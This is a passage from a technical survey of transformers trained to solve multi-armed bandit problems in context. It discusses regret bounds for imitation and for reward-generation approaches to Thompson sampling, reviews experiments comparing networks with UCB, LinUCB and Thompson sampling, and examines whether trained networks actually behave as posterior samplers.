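For the small network above, with $\ln\mathcal N\approx5\times10^5$, the whole-game bounds fall below the trivial value of 200 at roughly 500,000 games, again ignoring constants. That is about five times the 100,000 games in the experiment. These bounds assume that the target is among the candidates, which isn't quite true here because a softmax network can't reproduce a deterministic LinUCB exactly. Foster and colleagues extend their main results to that case.

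The improvement for deterministic experts depends on using the same weights in every round, as a transformer does. With a separate policy for each round, the gap returns to order $T^2/n$. For randomized experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the learner needs on the order of $T^2$ games in general. For example, suppose the expert tosses a coin in the first round and every later reward depends on the result. After $n$ recordings the learner can estimate the coin's bias only to within about $1/\sqrt n$, and an error of that size lowers the total reward by about $T/\sqrt n$. Ordinary bandits have no such irreversible first move. Foster and colleagues recover a linear dependence on the horizon under a similar condition, that one deviation from the expert loses little reward over the rest of the game. This condition seems plausible for UCB or Thompson sampling.

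These arguments do not carry over directly to DPT. Its loss uses the best arm as the label in every round of a history, so the product of the network's probabilities is not the likelihood of any game actually played. The distribution ratio also remains whenever another policy generated the histories.

Another option is to train the network on its own games, labeled by the expert, which is easy when the bandits are simulated. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the class of policies, this does no better in the worst case than training with the logarithmic loss on recorded games. They still expect it to help in practice, for reasons the usual assumptions are too coarse to capture.

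### What the guarantees take for granted

Theorems 9 and 11 hold for games of the length used in training, so they do not cover round 201 of a network trained on 200 rounds. Lin and colleagues saw in early experiments that their networks did not generalise well to longer games. Even for games of the training length, the error term grows with $T$ when $n$ is fixed. Therefore, no single trained network has been proven to have sublinear regret as the game gets longer, or logarithmic regret on a fixed problem, as UCB1 has.

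The transformer's guarantee is also weaker than LinUCB's because it averages over the prior. LinUCB has a worst-case guarantee for every problem that satisfies its assumptions, while a transformer trained to imitate it is only guaranteed to do well on average over the training problems.

The class must also contain a good approximation of the target. Lin and colleagues prove this for soft LinUCB, and later work tends to build on their result. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this type of bound to changing rewards. It assumes that the transformer can learn to approximate the expert's output distribution, citing Lin and colleagues in support. Its bound likewise requires a large model and dataset.

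Every bound with a training-error term is stated for the network with the highest likelihood, which gradient descent on a deep transformer is not guaranteed to find. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, prove convergence in a much simpler case and describe the result as the first of its kind for in-context reinforcement learning. Their network is a single attention head without softmax. It reads a short recorded run of $m$ steps together with a weight vector $\theta$, which defines an estimate $\theta^\top\phi$ of the value of an action with features $\phi$. It outputs an improved $\theta$ rather than choosing an action.

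The teacher is SARSA, a standard algorithm that moves each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i}\big[r_{i+1}+\gamma\,\theta^\top\phi_{i+1}-\theta^\top\phi_i\big]\,\phi_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ the discount. One head can compute this exactly, with the bracket as the product of query and key, much as in the LinUCB construction. Multiplying one of the head's two weight matrices by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged, so the best weights form a curve rather than a single point.

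Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and SARSA's. Liang and Lai prove that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the exact expected loss converges exponentially fast to a point on the curve if the weights start close enough to it, with certain blocks set to zero. The training problems must also be varied enough, including having features and prediction errors that vary in every direction. A similar theorem covers actor-critic methods, which adjust a policy as well as a value estimate. The theorems do not cover training from an arbitrary starting point.

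With $\gamma=0$, the SARSA update becomes the gradient step for least squares. Each layer of the LinUCB construction computes the same step, apart from the penalty term. The conditions on the training problems rule out training on $\gamma=0$ alone, because they require the discounted features of the next step to vary too. Exploration also happens outside the network, where an $\varepsilon$-greedy rule uses the updated estimates. The theorem therefore shows that gradient training can find the weights for one learning step, but it does not bound regret.

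## Regret bounds from a model's prediction error

Imitation trains a network to predict which arm to play. A network can instead learn to predict rewards, and a fixed rule can turn the predictions into choices. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that becomes Thompson sampling when the predictions are exact. The paper bounds the rule's Bayesian regret by the network's error in predicting the next reward, and the bound contains no distribution ratio.

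### Generating the missing rewards

Imagine a table with a row for each arm and a column for each round. Each cell holds the reward that the arm would pay in that round. Someone who could see the whole table would always play the arm whose row has the highest average. The learner sees only one cell per round, so its uncertainty is entirely about the other cells. In each round, the algorithm of Cai and colleagues does the following:

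1. It copies the rewards observed so far into an empty table.
2. For each arm, the network predicts the next reward from that arm's earlier rewards. The program draws a reward from this prediction, writes it into an empty cell, and feeds it back to the network as if it were real. This continues until the row is full.
3. The program averages each row, observed and drawn rewards together, and plays the arm with the highest average.
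4. It records the real reward and discards all the drawn ones.

In the two-arm example, B has 2 successes in 4 pulls. Success rates in the training problems are uniform, so the exact prediction after $s$ successes in $n$ pulls is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. B's next pull therefore succeeds with probability $3/6$. If the program draws a success, the next prediction rises to $4/7$, so two successes in a row have probability $\frac36\cdot\frac47=\frac27$. Thompson sampling draws a success rate $p$ from B's posterior, Beta(3, 3). Averaged over $p$, two pulls at that rate both succeed with the same probability, $\mathbb{E}[p^2]=\frac27$.

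The two calculations agree for sequences of any length, because multiplying the one-step predictions gives the joint probability of the whole sequence. In a long row, the average settles near some value, and across repeated fillings these values follow a Beta(3, 3) distribution for B and Beta(13, 5) for A. Comparing the rows is then the same as comparing one posterior draw per arm, and B has the higher average about 16% of the time.

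The program has to feed each drawn reward back into the network. If it drew all of B's rewards independently with probability $1/2$, B's long-run average would always be near 0.50 and A's near 0.72, so the program would follow the greedy rule and play A every time. If it instead drew a single reward per arm and played the arm with the higher one, it would keep playing the worse arm even after learning the means. With means of 0.7 and 0.5 and ties broken at random, it would play the worse arm 40% of the time and lose 0.08 per round on average. Several earlier papers had proposed the single draw. When Cai and colleagues tried both variants with the same trained network, the single draw had linear regret and the independent draws explored too little.

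### From prediction error to regret

The training loss for one arm is the log-loss over a full row of $T$ rewards,

$$\ell(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\hat p\,(Y_t\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1})\Big].$$

Let $p^*$ be the exact predictions and $\varepsilon=\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)$ the network's excess loss. By the chain rule, $\varepsilon$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of a whole row and the distribution the network generates.

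Cai and colleagues make two assumptions about the bandits. The rows of different arms are independent, and the order of the rewards within a row carries no information. Then, for any way of choosing the arms up to the current round, the average divergence between the true posterior over the table and the network's filled-in tables is at most $K\varepsilon$. (Their Proposition 2 prints the two distributions in the opposite order, but the proof establishes this one.)

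The proof reveals the table one cell at a time, once with rewards from $p^*$ and once with rewards from $\hat p$. The same rule picks the next cell in both cases, so the picks add nothing to the divergence. Each reward adds the network's prediction error at that point in the arm's row. Since order does not matter, these errors add up to $\varepsilon$ per row and $K\varepsilon$ for the table. The learner's real history covers the first few cells, and the drawn rewards cover the rest. No term is negative, so the drawn rewards add at most $K\varepsilon$.

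The regret theorem, multiplied by $T$ because the paper states regret per round, is

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{KT\ln K}{2}} + T\sqrt{\frac{K\varepsilon}{2}}.$$

The first term is a bound for exact Thompson sampling. It rests on a later analysis by Russo and Van Roy, which shows that the square of the expected loss in a round is at most $K/2$ times the information the round gives about the best arm. The total of this information over all rounds is at most $\ln K$.

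The second term accounts for imperfect predictions. If the network also generated the real rewards, its predictions would be exact and only the first term would apply. The divergence between the real table and the simulated one is $K\varepsilon$, so by Pinsker's inequality the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most $\sqrt{K\varepsilon/2}$. This step works for any policy, including one trained by reinforcement learning inside the simulation. However, regret can be negative, because the benchmark is the arm with the best row average and a lucky learner can beat it. Allowing for that would at most double the second term.

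### What replaces the distribution ratio

An imitating network has to respond to whole histories, and the policy choosing the arms determines which histories occur. Here the network has to predict an arm's next reward from that arm's earlier ones, and the policy determines only how far along each arm's row of rewards the network reads. UCB, for example, tends to stop pulling an arm after early failures. The network has seen rows that start this way, and the rewards that followed, because it trains on every row to its full length.

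Cai and colleagues' theorem assumes training data with $T$ rewards for each arm, which logs of a bandit algorithm do not contain. They suggest filling the gaps by resampling each arm's recorded rewards, but the theorem does not cover data completed in this way.

The test bandits must also come from the training distribution, because $\varepsilon$ is an average over that distribution. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) cites earlier work in which Thompson sampling had linear regret when its prior gave the true problem very little weight.

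Choosing arms this way also takes far more computation than using a DPT. With 10 arms and 500 rounds, filling the table in every round takes about 2.4 million draws in total, while a DPT runs its network 500 times. Cai and colleagues reduced the computation by generating only 500 rewards per arm when the horizon is long, and found little loss in performance.

### How small the error has to be

Because $\varepsilon$ sums errors over a whole row, it can grow with the horizon $T$. If the network's predictions are off by a constant amount per reward, $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $T$ and the penalty grows like $T^{1.5}$. If the network is an exact Bayesian learner with the wrong prior, $\varepsilon$ is at most the divergence between the two priors, and the penalty grows like $T$.

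Suppose the true success rates are uniform but the network's predictions match a Beta(2, 2) prior, which slightly favours rates near one half. After the 20-round history, Thompson sampling with this wrong prior would play B with probability 15.9% instead of 16.0%. Yet the excess prediction loss over 500 rewards is about 0.20, and with ten arms the bound's penalty is about 1 per round, the most any learner can lose. Random play on ten such arms loses about 0.41 per round, and the whole bound is lower than that only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.013.

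Cai and colleagues do not report $\varepsilon$ for their networks or compute the value of the bound. Held-out data give $\ell(\hat p)$, but $\ell(p^*)$ is unknown unless the bandits come from a known simulator. The theorem also does not determine how much training data a network needs to reach a given $\varepsilon$. The imitation bound of Lin and colleagues is loose, but it depends directly on the number of training games and the size of the network.

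Cai and colleagues show that a penalty in every round can actually occur, using a bandit with two kinds of arm. Safe arms succeed half the time. Each risky arm is equally likely to have a success rate of 3/4 or 1/4, but the network's predictions give the higher rate a weight of only $1/T^2$. If there is a safe arm, Thompson sampling with these predictions has at most a $K/T$ chance of ever playing a risky arm, which is 2% for 10 arms and 500 rounds. When there are also good risky arms, it therefore almost never finds one and loses 0.25 per round.

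The excess loss in this example grows like $\frac12\ln T$, so it does not show that a fixed excess loss must cause constant regret per round. With a fixed prior that gives the good rate some weight, Thompson sampling would eventually find the good arm, but the prior here changes as the horizon grows.

### Experiments with generated rewards

Cai and colleagues ran their experiments with small feed-forward networks, not transformers. For each arm, the networks received a description, the average reward, and a function of the pull count. The theorem allows any sequence model, including a transformer, but the experiments do not test whether a transformer can learn good predictions from the raw reward sequence.

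In the synthetic experiment, each bandit had ten arms, each described by two numbers. The network trained on 2,500 arms with reward sequences of length 500. Its average regret over 500 bandits was nearly as low as that of Thompson sampling with the true prior. Both did better than UCB, Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, and a Thompson sampler built on a linear model of a network's predictions.

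The second experiment used headlines and click rates for about 11,400 articles from the Microsoft News Dataset, with the click rates shifted to centre on one half. DistilBERT, a small language model, processed the headlines. The versions that used headlines had the lowest regret, but the gain over Thompson sampling with a uniform prior was modest. The paper plots regret but does not tabulate it.

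In theory, descriptions help most when there are many arms. If the predictions are exact, and $S$ arms on average have more than a $1/T$ chance of being best given their descriptions, the regret is at most

$$K-S+\sqrt{\frac{S\,T\ln K}{2}}.$$

With 1,000 arms, 10,000 rounds and $S=20$, this gives about 1,800, compared with 5,900 without descriptions.

Cai and colleagues also compared their reward predictor with a DPT-style network of nearly the same design, trained to predict the best arm. The two had similar regret with 2,500 training arms, but the reward predictor had much lower regret with 25. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because a best-arm label shows only which arm is best, while the rewards also show how much better it is.

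### Bandits with changing contexts

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees new information, called the context, before each choice, such as features of the current user. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) extended the method to this setting in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*. Their algorithm, TS-Gen, generates future contexts and every arm's missing rewards, including those of arms the learner did not play in past rounds. It then fits a policy, a rule that maps contexts to arms, to the completed table and applies it to the current context.

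Regret is now measured against the policy that the same fitting procedure would produce from the true table. In total rather than per round, the theorem is

$$\text{regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{KTH}{2}}+T\sqrt{2\varepsilon_K},$$

where $\varepsilon_K$ is the excess loss summed over all arms. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the fitted policy's choices on the $T$ contexts are at the start of the game. For two arms and a linear policy with $d$ features, it is at most of order $d\ln T$. If each arm has excess loss $\varepsilon$, then $\varepsilon_K=K\varepsilon$ and the penalty is twice as large as without contexts.

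The error is multiplied by only one factor of $T$ because the proof compares the algorithm's choice in each round with that of exact Thompson sampling given the same history. An early mistake changes the later histories, but the same limit on the error applies after any history. The imitation proof instead bounds the loss from each departure by a whole game's reward, which gives its factor of $T^2$.

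The theorem assumes that the learner's choices do not affect the contexts, that the order of the rounds carries no information, and that the arms' rewards are independent given the contexts. The algorithm must also know the distribution of the contexts.

Zhang and colleagues tested TS-Gen on 500 bandits in each of two settings, with 10 arms, 500 rounds and 0/1 rewards. One setting used simulated features and the other used real headlines with simulated clicks. The predictors were again feed-forward networks with summary statistics. Three of the five baselines used the same network. One chose the arm with the highest predicted reward, one did the same but with 10% random play, and one sampled arms by a softmax of the predictions. The other two baselines were LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling. TS-Gen had the lowest regret in both settings. Networks trained on fewer arms tended to have both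 higher prediction loss and higher regret, consistent with the theorem. TS-Gen received the actual contexts of each game in advance, which made the task somewhat easier.

### Thompson sampling without generation

Two later papers use large pretrained transformers without generating rewards. *PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses TabICL, a transformer trained to predict one column of a data table from the others. TabICL learned from a wide range of synthetic data sets and needs no training on earlier bandits. Its output describes the next noisy reward, but Thompson sampling needs the uncertainty about the mean reward.

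PFN-TS estimates that uncertainty from how much the predicted mean changes as the network is given the first 2, 4, 8, ... past rounds. Large changes late in the sequence indicate that the mean is still uncertain. PFN-TS then draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution with the estimated variance and plays the arm with the highest value. With 1,000 past rounds, estimating the variance takes about ten predictions per arm instead of hundreds of draws.

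The regret theorem compares the algorithm with exact Thompson sampling under TabICL's training prior. Let $\delta_t$ be the largest total variation distance, over all possible histories, between the two methods' action distributions in round $t$. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, these differences add at most $\sum_t(T-t+1)\,\delta_t$ to the regret. The theorem avoids a distribution ratio by requiring accuracy after every history, even those that almost never occur. A difference of 0.001 in every round of a 10,000-round game would add about 50,000 to the bound, five times the largest possible regret.

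| Method | Error term in total regret | What the error measures |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, round by round | $T^2\sqrt{2\mathcal R\ln(NT/\delta)/n}$ | fit to action labels in $n$ logged games |
| Generated rewards | $T\sqrt{K\varepsilon/2}$ | excess prediction loss for one arm's full row |
| Generated rewards with contexts | $T\sqrt{2\varepsilon_K}$ | excess prediction loss summed over the arms |
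| PFN-TS | $\sum_t(T-t+1)\,\delta_t$ | worst error in action probabilities over all histories |

Over 10,000 rounds, with five runs per problem, PFN-TS had the lowest regret on six of eight synthetic problems and six of eight problems built from classification data sets. On one nonlinear problem its regret was 233, compared with 680 for the best competitor, but on a linear problem it was 261, compared with 67 for linear Thompson sampling. A variant that drew a single noisy reward per arm did much worse, as in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

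Gupta, Tavker and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models*, get randomness by resampling the history with replacement in each round. They give the resampled history to a frozen transformer and play the arm with the highest predicted reward. They tested this over 10,000 rounds on problems built from classification data sets. With TabPFN, another transformer for data tables, resampling gave a regret of 4,074 on a letter-recognition problem, compared with 4,481 for the greedy rule and 4,342 for sampling arms in proportion to their predicted rewards. On a forest-cover problem, resampling and proportional sampling had almost equal regret, at 2,752 and 2,761, and the greedy rule was best on the two easiest problems. The paper sketches how a regret bound might look but leaves the proof to future work.

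## Regret measured in experiments

The regret bounds are too loose to predict the regret of a small trained network over a few hundred rounds, so researchers measure it in simulation. They draw new bandits from a known distribution, run the frozen network and several classical rules on each one from an empty history, and average each method's regret over the bandits.

Duan and colleagues ran similar comparisons in 2016, using RL² with recurrent networks. RL² beat Thompson sampling with 5 arms and 10 rounds, but did worse than the approximate Gittins index with 50 arms and 500 rounds. A recurrent network compresses the whole history into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can access every round. Wang, Pan and colleagues compared the two designs on a pricing problem by replacing their 12-layer transformer with an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. The LSTM had higher regret with either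 5 or 12 layers.

### Transformers against UCB and Thompson sampling

Lee and colleagues trained DPT on five-armed bandits with means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and Gaussian reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The training histories ran to 500 rounds. On 200 new bandits from the same distribution, the network's regret over 500 rounds was similar to that of UCB and Thompson sampling. The Thompson sampling baseline assumed a Gaussian prior, while the training prior was uniform, so it was not exactly the policy that DPT is meant to learn. Similar regret also does not show that the network makes the same choices as these algorithms.

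The network also received finished histories of random pulls and made a single choice after each one. It did much better than a rule that picks the arm with the highest average, and about as well as Thompson sampling. An arm with two lucky pulls can have the highest average, and the network had learned to discount such arms.

In the linear experiment, the network had much lower regret than the feature-blind Thompson sampler that produced its training histories, and it came close to LinUCB, which received the arms' features as input. The network did not receive the features but could still learn them, because each arm had the same features in every training problem, so the rewards of different arms were correlated in the same way across problems.

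Lin and colleagues ran two experiments of 200 rounds, each with 500 test games. In the linear bandit experiment, with 10 arms and 5 features, the network learned to copy LinUCB. The coordinates of $\theta$ were uniform between 0 and 1, and those of the arms were uniform between $-1$ and 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.5, about twice the typical spread of the mean rewards, so a single pull gave little information about an arm's mean reward. The network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and the greedy rule, and slightly higher regret than LinUCB.

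The other experiment used five arms with 0/1 rewards. The network learned to predict the best arm from 100,000 histories, half from random play and half from Thompson sampling. Its regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, and both were higher than UCB's. This objective trains the network to imitate Thompson sampling, so the network had succeeded at its task. To get lower regret here, it would have needed another objective, such as copying UCB or maximising reward.

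### Training on the network's own games

In these experiments the training histories came from some other player, but a deployed network plays on from histories that it has produced itself. A simple inequality shows why it matters which histories the loss covers. If the network gives the best arm probability $p$ after some history, its expected regret in the next round is at most

$$\Delta_{\max}(1-p)\;\le\;-\Delta_{\max}\ln p,$$

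where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap. The right side is the training loss for that history, times a constant. Wang, Pan and colleagues use this to show that the total loss on the network's own histories bounds its regret. A low loss on somebody else's histories gives no such guarantee.

Their remedy is to add the network's own games to the training data. For the first 50 of 130 training iterations, all histories come from a logging algorithm. After that, about two thirds come from the latest version of the network playing simulated bandits, and each of these is labeled with the true best arm. Generating games with the network is slow, so the later phase uses only about 50,000 of them, compared with a pool of a million logged histories.

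Training a model on data it generates may not converge, because each update changes the next batch. Wang, Pan and colleagues argue that this problem does not arise here, because the correct prediction for a given history is the same however the history was produced. Every batch therefore has the same optimum, provided the network can represent it.

That argument requires a logging algorithm that chooses its arms from the history alone, but the one in their main experiments uses the number of the best arm. In round $t$, it adds a random offset of $-2$, $-1$, 1 or 2 to that number with probability $2/\sqrt t$ (always, in the first four rounds) and otherwise plays the best arm. Every logged game therefore contains only arms within two places of the best one, out of 20.

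Suppose a network has learned perfectly from these games alone and opens with arm 12. In the training data, the logger plays arm 12 in round 1 only when the best arm is 10, 11, 13 or 14, so the network puts all its probability on those four. If it then plays 13, only 11 and 14 remain possible. Playing either one in round 3 creates a history that the logger could never produce. From then on, the training data don't constrain the network's choices, and it has tried only three of the 20 arms.

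On linear bandits, pricing and a stocking problem, networks trained partly on their own histories had clearly lower regret throughout the later phase of training than networks trained without them. The same was true of networks with the DPT architecture on 20-armed bandits. Performance was similar when logged histories made up 10%, 33% or 66% of the data in this phase, but worse at 90%. Replacing the logger with UCB, or with an equal mixture of UCB and the original logger, made little difference to the final result.

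Including the network's own games covers the histories it will encounter and dilutes data that leak the answer, and these comparisons do not separate the two effects. The version with UCB as the logger does not leak the answer, but it always included self-generated games, so it does not show how much they add to data that do not leak.

*In-Context Curiosity* (2025) deliberately leaks the best arm's identity into its training data to make a DPT exploit too early. There are three low-noise arms, and the logger plays the best one with probability 0.8 plus a random share of the remaining 0.2, or 87% of the time on average. A perfect learner would therefore be 87% sure that the first arm it pulls is the best, before counting the reward.

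### Beating the baselines in short games

Wang, Pan and colleagues report that their final network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling on 20-armed bandits over 100 rounds. They attribute this to the network's use of information about the distribution of problems and to its being greedier than rules designed for long games.

Both reasons are plausible for a game this short. The arm means are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the best of 20 arms has an expected mean of about 1.87. A rule that begins by pulling every arm once incurs a regret of about 37 in those rounds, while random play incurs about 187 over the whole game. A learner that knows the distribution can stop searching as soon as it finds an arm that gives a reward of about 1.9.

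The baselines make the size of the advantage harder to interpret. The paper gives the UCB bonus for arm $a$ as $\sqrt{2\ln T}/\min\{1, N_a\}$, which equals 3.03 for every arm that has been pulled at least once. Equal bonuses cancel, so the rule is greedy after one pull of each arm. The printed Thompson sampler has the same problem, because the variance of its draws stays at 3.03. Its regret would grow by about 0.94 per round even if it had estimated every mean perfectly. The "min" in these formulas may be a misprint for "max". If the experiments used the formulas as printed, the network beat two rules that are much weaker than the classical ones.

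They also compared the network with posterior sampling on a small test with 20 arms and only four possible bandits, all of which the posterior sampler was given. The network again had lower regret, mainly because posterior sampling made worse choices in the first rounds. We would expect this if the network explores less than its training target does.

### Changed rewards and longer games

Results outside the training distribution are mixed. Lee and colleagues changed the standard deviation of the noise at test time and found that DPT still performed well, measured by regret after 500 rounds. Lin and colleagues found in early experiments, for which they give no figures, that their networks did not generalise well to shifted reward distributions or longer games.

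When only the noise changes, the average rewards still lie mostly between 0 and 1, as in training, and the main error is in the network's confidence. Suppose the network has fitted its training data exactly, so that it treats every reward as having a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true value is 0.6, 40 pulls carry only as much information as 10 did in training, but the network still weighs them as 40 and may settle on an arm too early. When the means move, for example to between 2 and 3, the network receives histories unlike any in its training data, and its output is unpredictable.

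Wang, Pan and colleagues trained a network on pricing problems with a noise variance of 0.2, and it kept its lead over the baselines when tested at 0.1 and 0.3. These are mild changes, and a price affects what the seller learns more smoothly than the choice of an arm does.

A network trained on 200 rounds has never processed 400, and to keep its regret logarithmic in the longer game it would have to keep lowering the probability of inferior arms below the lowest values it has learned. One practical fix is a context window, which limits the network to the most recent rounds. Wang, Pan and colleagues used a window on the stocking problem, where each round's choice is how much stock to order. After training on 100 rounds, the network had lower regret than the baselines over 200 rounds.

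On a bandit with fixed rewards, a network that sees only a window of recent rounds can have linear regret. With a window of 100 rounds, it cannot distinguish an arm it last tried 101 rounds ago from one it has never tried. If it keeps retesting such arms, its regret grows at a constant average rate. With five arms, four of them worse than the best by 0.2, testing each inferior arm once per window adds 0.8 to the regret every 100 rounds, or 80 over 10,000 rounds. A network that stops testing them avoids this regret but can no longer correct an early mistake.

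More recent experiments cover longer games, though mostly with models that are not trained from scratch on bandits. In 2026, Tan and colleagues ran tabular transformers for 10,000 rounds, but these models predict rewards and a separate rule chooses the arm. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on 50-round bandits still performed comparably to the classical rules over 300 rounds, and those trained by reinforcement learning varied more in their worst cases when the reward distribution changed. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) tests a transformer on up to 20 arms, but scores it on identifying the best arm within a fixed budget, not on the reward lost along the way.

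The training mixture can also make a network more robust. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) trains transformers to predict sequences of bits and turns the predictions into decisions. A network trained on a specially designed mixture had vanishing regret on all eight test processes, four of which drifted over time. It also did just as well as a more specialised network on the distribution that network was trained on. This problem is easier than a bandit because the learner sees every bit whatever it decides, so it never has to explore.

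### Predicting rewards when the arms are related

DPT needs to know the best arm of every training problem, and algorithm distillation can at best match the algorithm that produced its data. Mukherjee, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning*, wanted to avoid both limits. Their transformer outputs a predicted reward for every arm, and training minimises the squared error

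$$\big(\hat r_t(a_t) - r_t\big)^2$$

on the arm that the logging algorithm actually played. In a new game, the basic version plays the arm with the highest prediction. A second version samples arms by a softmax of the predictions with a temperature of 0.05.

The basic version is greedy, and greedy rules have linear regret on ordinary bandits. It does better here because the arms share a structure. The linear experiment had 10 arms and two features, so all ten means depend on two unknown numbers, and a few pulls of different arms are enough to estimate all the means. The network trained on 200,000 problems of 25 rounds each, all logged by a Thompson sampler that ignored the features. On 200 test problems, its regret was close to LinUCB's and lower than Thompson sampling's.

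LinUCB assumes that rewards are linear. In a test with nonlinear rewards, six arms and 50 rounds, both versions of the reward predictor had lower regret than LinUCB and the other baselines, and the softmax version did slightly better than the greedy one. Both versions also had the lowest regret in simulations based on MovieLens and Yelp ratings, where each user was a bandit problem and each film or business category was an arm.

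Mukherjee and colleagues then gradually removed the shared structure by giving more of the ten arms new random features in every problem. The network's advantage shrank as the number of new arms grew. When all ten were new, its regret was similar to that of Thompson sampling without features. A network can exploit only relations between arms that stay the same across problems.

Varying the logging algorithm in the linear setting changed the ranking of the methods. The third method in the table is DPT with guessed labels, where the label is the arm that looked best in the logged record.

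| Logging algorithm | Reward prediction | Algorithm distillation | DPT with guessed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling without features | almost matches LinUCB | poor | poor |
| LinUCB | poor | matches LinUCB | poor |
| Uniform random play | matches LinUCB | worst of all | poor |

Reward prediction needs data on every arm, and LinUCB stops pulling the inferior arms too quickly to provide it. Algorithm distillation imitates the algorithm that collected the data, so it does well only when that algorithm does. DPT does worse with guessed labels because a record of 25 rounds contains only two or three pulls per arm on average, which is often too few to identify the best arm. DPT with true labels does not have this problem.

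Mukherjee and colleagues measured each method's exploration by counting the different arms it played from a given round to the end of the game. By about round 10, DPT with guessed labels was playing only a few arms, and these were often not the best. The reward predictor first tried arms that had often been best in the training problems, then narrowed its choice using the rewards of the current game. The paper's theorem covers prediction error rather than regret, and shows that the excess error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt M$ with the number $M$ of training problems.

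### What an average curve leaves out

Most of these papers report the average regret over test games, with a band for the standard error or standard deviation. The average can be low even if the network occasionally settles on a bad arm for good. Suppose a network has a regret of 10 after 500 rounds in 98% of its games. In the other 2%, it settles on an arm whose mean reward is 0.2 below the best arm's, and its regret is about 100. Its average regret is 11.8, the same as that of a network with a regret of 11.8 in every game.

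The two networks' average regret diverges in longer games. Over 5,000 rounds, each locked game has a regret of about 1,000, which raises the average by 20, and this increase grows in proportion to the length of the game. At 500 rounds, the locked games raise the average by only 1.8. With 200 test games, the locked games alone produce a standard error of about 0.9, and ordinary variation between games makes it larger, so an experiment of this size might not detect the difference.

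If the failures are rarer, the sample may contain none. The table gives the probability of that when the learner locks on to a bad arm in one game in 200.

| Experiment | Arms | Rounds | Test games | Chance that no test game locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Gaussian rewards | 5 | 500 | 200 | 37% |
| Lin and colleagues, linear and 0/1 rewards | 10 and 5 | 200 | 500 | 8% |
| Wang, Pan and colleagues, Gaussian rewards | 20 | 100 | 100 | 61% |
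| Mukherjee and colleagues, linear rewards | 10 | 25 | 200 | 37% |

Short games also make it hard to tell logarithmic regret from linear regret. In the five-armed experiment of Lee and colleagues, UCB1's logarithmic rate does not yet show when the mean rewards of the two best arms differ by less than about 0.075. With five means drawn uniformly, the gap is that small in about 32% of problems.

A small permanent error is just as hard to see, because a policy that spends 1% of rounds on an arm that is worse by 0.2 loses only 1 unit of reward over 500 rounds.

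The distribution of regret over individual games and the share of games in which the network never plays the best arm in the second half would be more informative than the average regret. When the test bandits have random means, the second-best arm is often nearly as good as the best, so settling on it adds little regret. On a fixed bandit with one arm at 0.7 and four at 0.5, settling on any wrong arm adds 0.2 expected regret per round.

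Even the full distribution of regret would not identify which rule a network follows, because different rules can agree on nearly all the histories that come up in ordinary play. Wu and colleagues therefore search for the histories on which the candidate rules disagree most, and fix that set before looking at the network's choices.

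## Whether trained networks really follow UCB or Thompson sampling

A network can match the regret of Thompson sampling without following it. Suppose a random player produced the 20-round history, so that every order of the same 20 results is equally likely. Thompson sampling plays B 16% of the time whatever the order. A network might instead play B 26% of the time after half of the orders and 6% after the other half. Both play B 16% of the time on average, and the order contains no information about the arms, so their expected regret in the next round is the same.

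Regret is also a poor measure of how a learner chooses between nearly equal arms, because either choice adds little to it. To find out which rule a network follows, we have to look at its action probabilities.

### Two properties of every posterior sampler

In theory, a perfectly trained DPT is Thompson sampling with the training prior. Chen and colleagues tested whether trained networks are posterior samplers of any kind. By their definition, a network qualifies if some prior and some fixed rule $\kappa(a\mid\theta)$ satisfy

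$$\pi(a\mid D) = \int \kappa(a\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

for every history $D$. In Thompson sampling, $\kappa$ plays the best arm for $\theta$. The prior need not be the training prior, so a network that has learned a slightly wrong prior still qualifies.

Every such network depends on the history only through a sufficient statistic. The posterior is the prior times the probability of each reward, and the order of the factors in a product doesn't matter. With 0/1 rewards, the product depends only on each arm's pull count $N_a$ and reward sum $S_a$. With Gaussian rewards of known variance $\sigma^2$,

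$$\prod_t e^{-(r_t-\mu_{a_t})^2/2\sigma^2}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_a \frac{\mu_a S_a}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\mu_a^2N_a}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

because the squares of the rewards do not involve the means. Rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from one arm therefore count exactly as much as three rewards of 0.5. For linear bandits, the statistic consists of the two sums in LinUCB's formula.

The action probabilities of a posterior sampler also form a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value:

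$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a\mid D_{n+m})\mid D_n\big]=\pi(a\mid D_n),$$

provided the $m$ new rounds come from the sampler's own predictions. The reason is that $\pi(a\mid D)$ is the expected value of $\kappa(a\mid\theta)$ given the history, and the average of all better-informed expectations is the present one.

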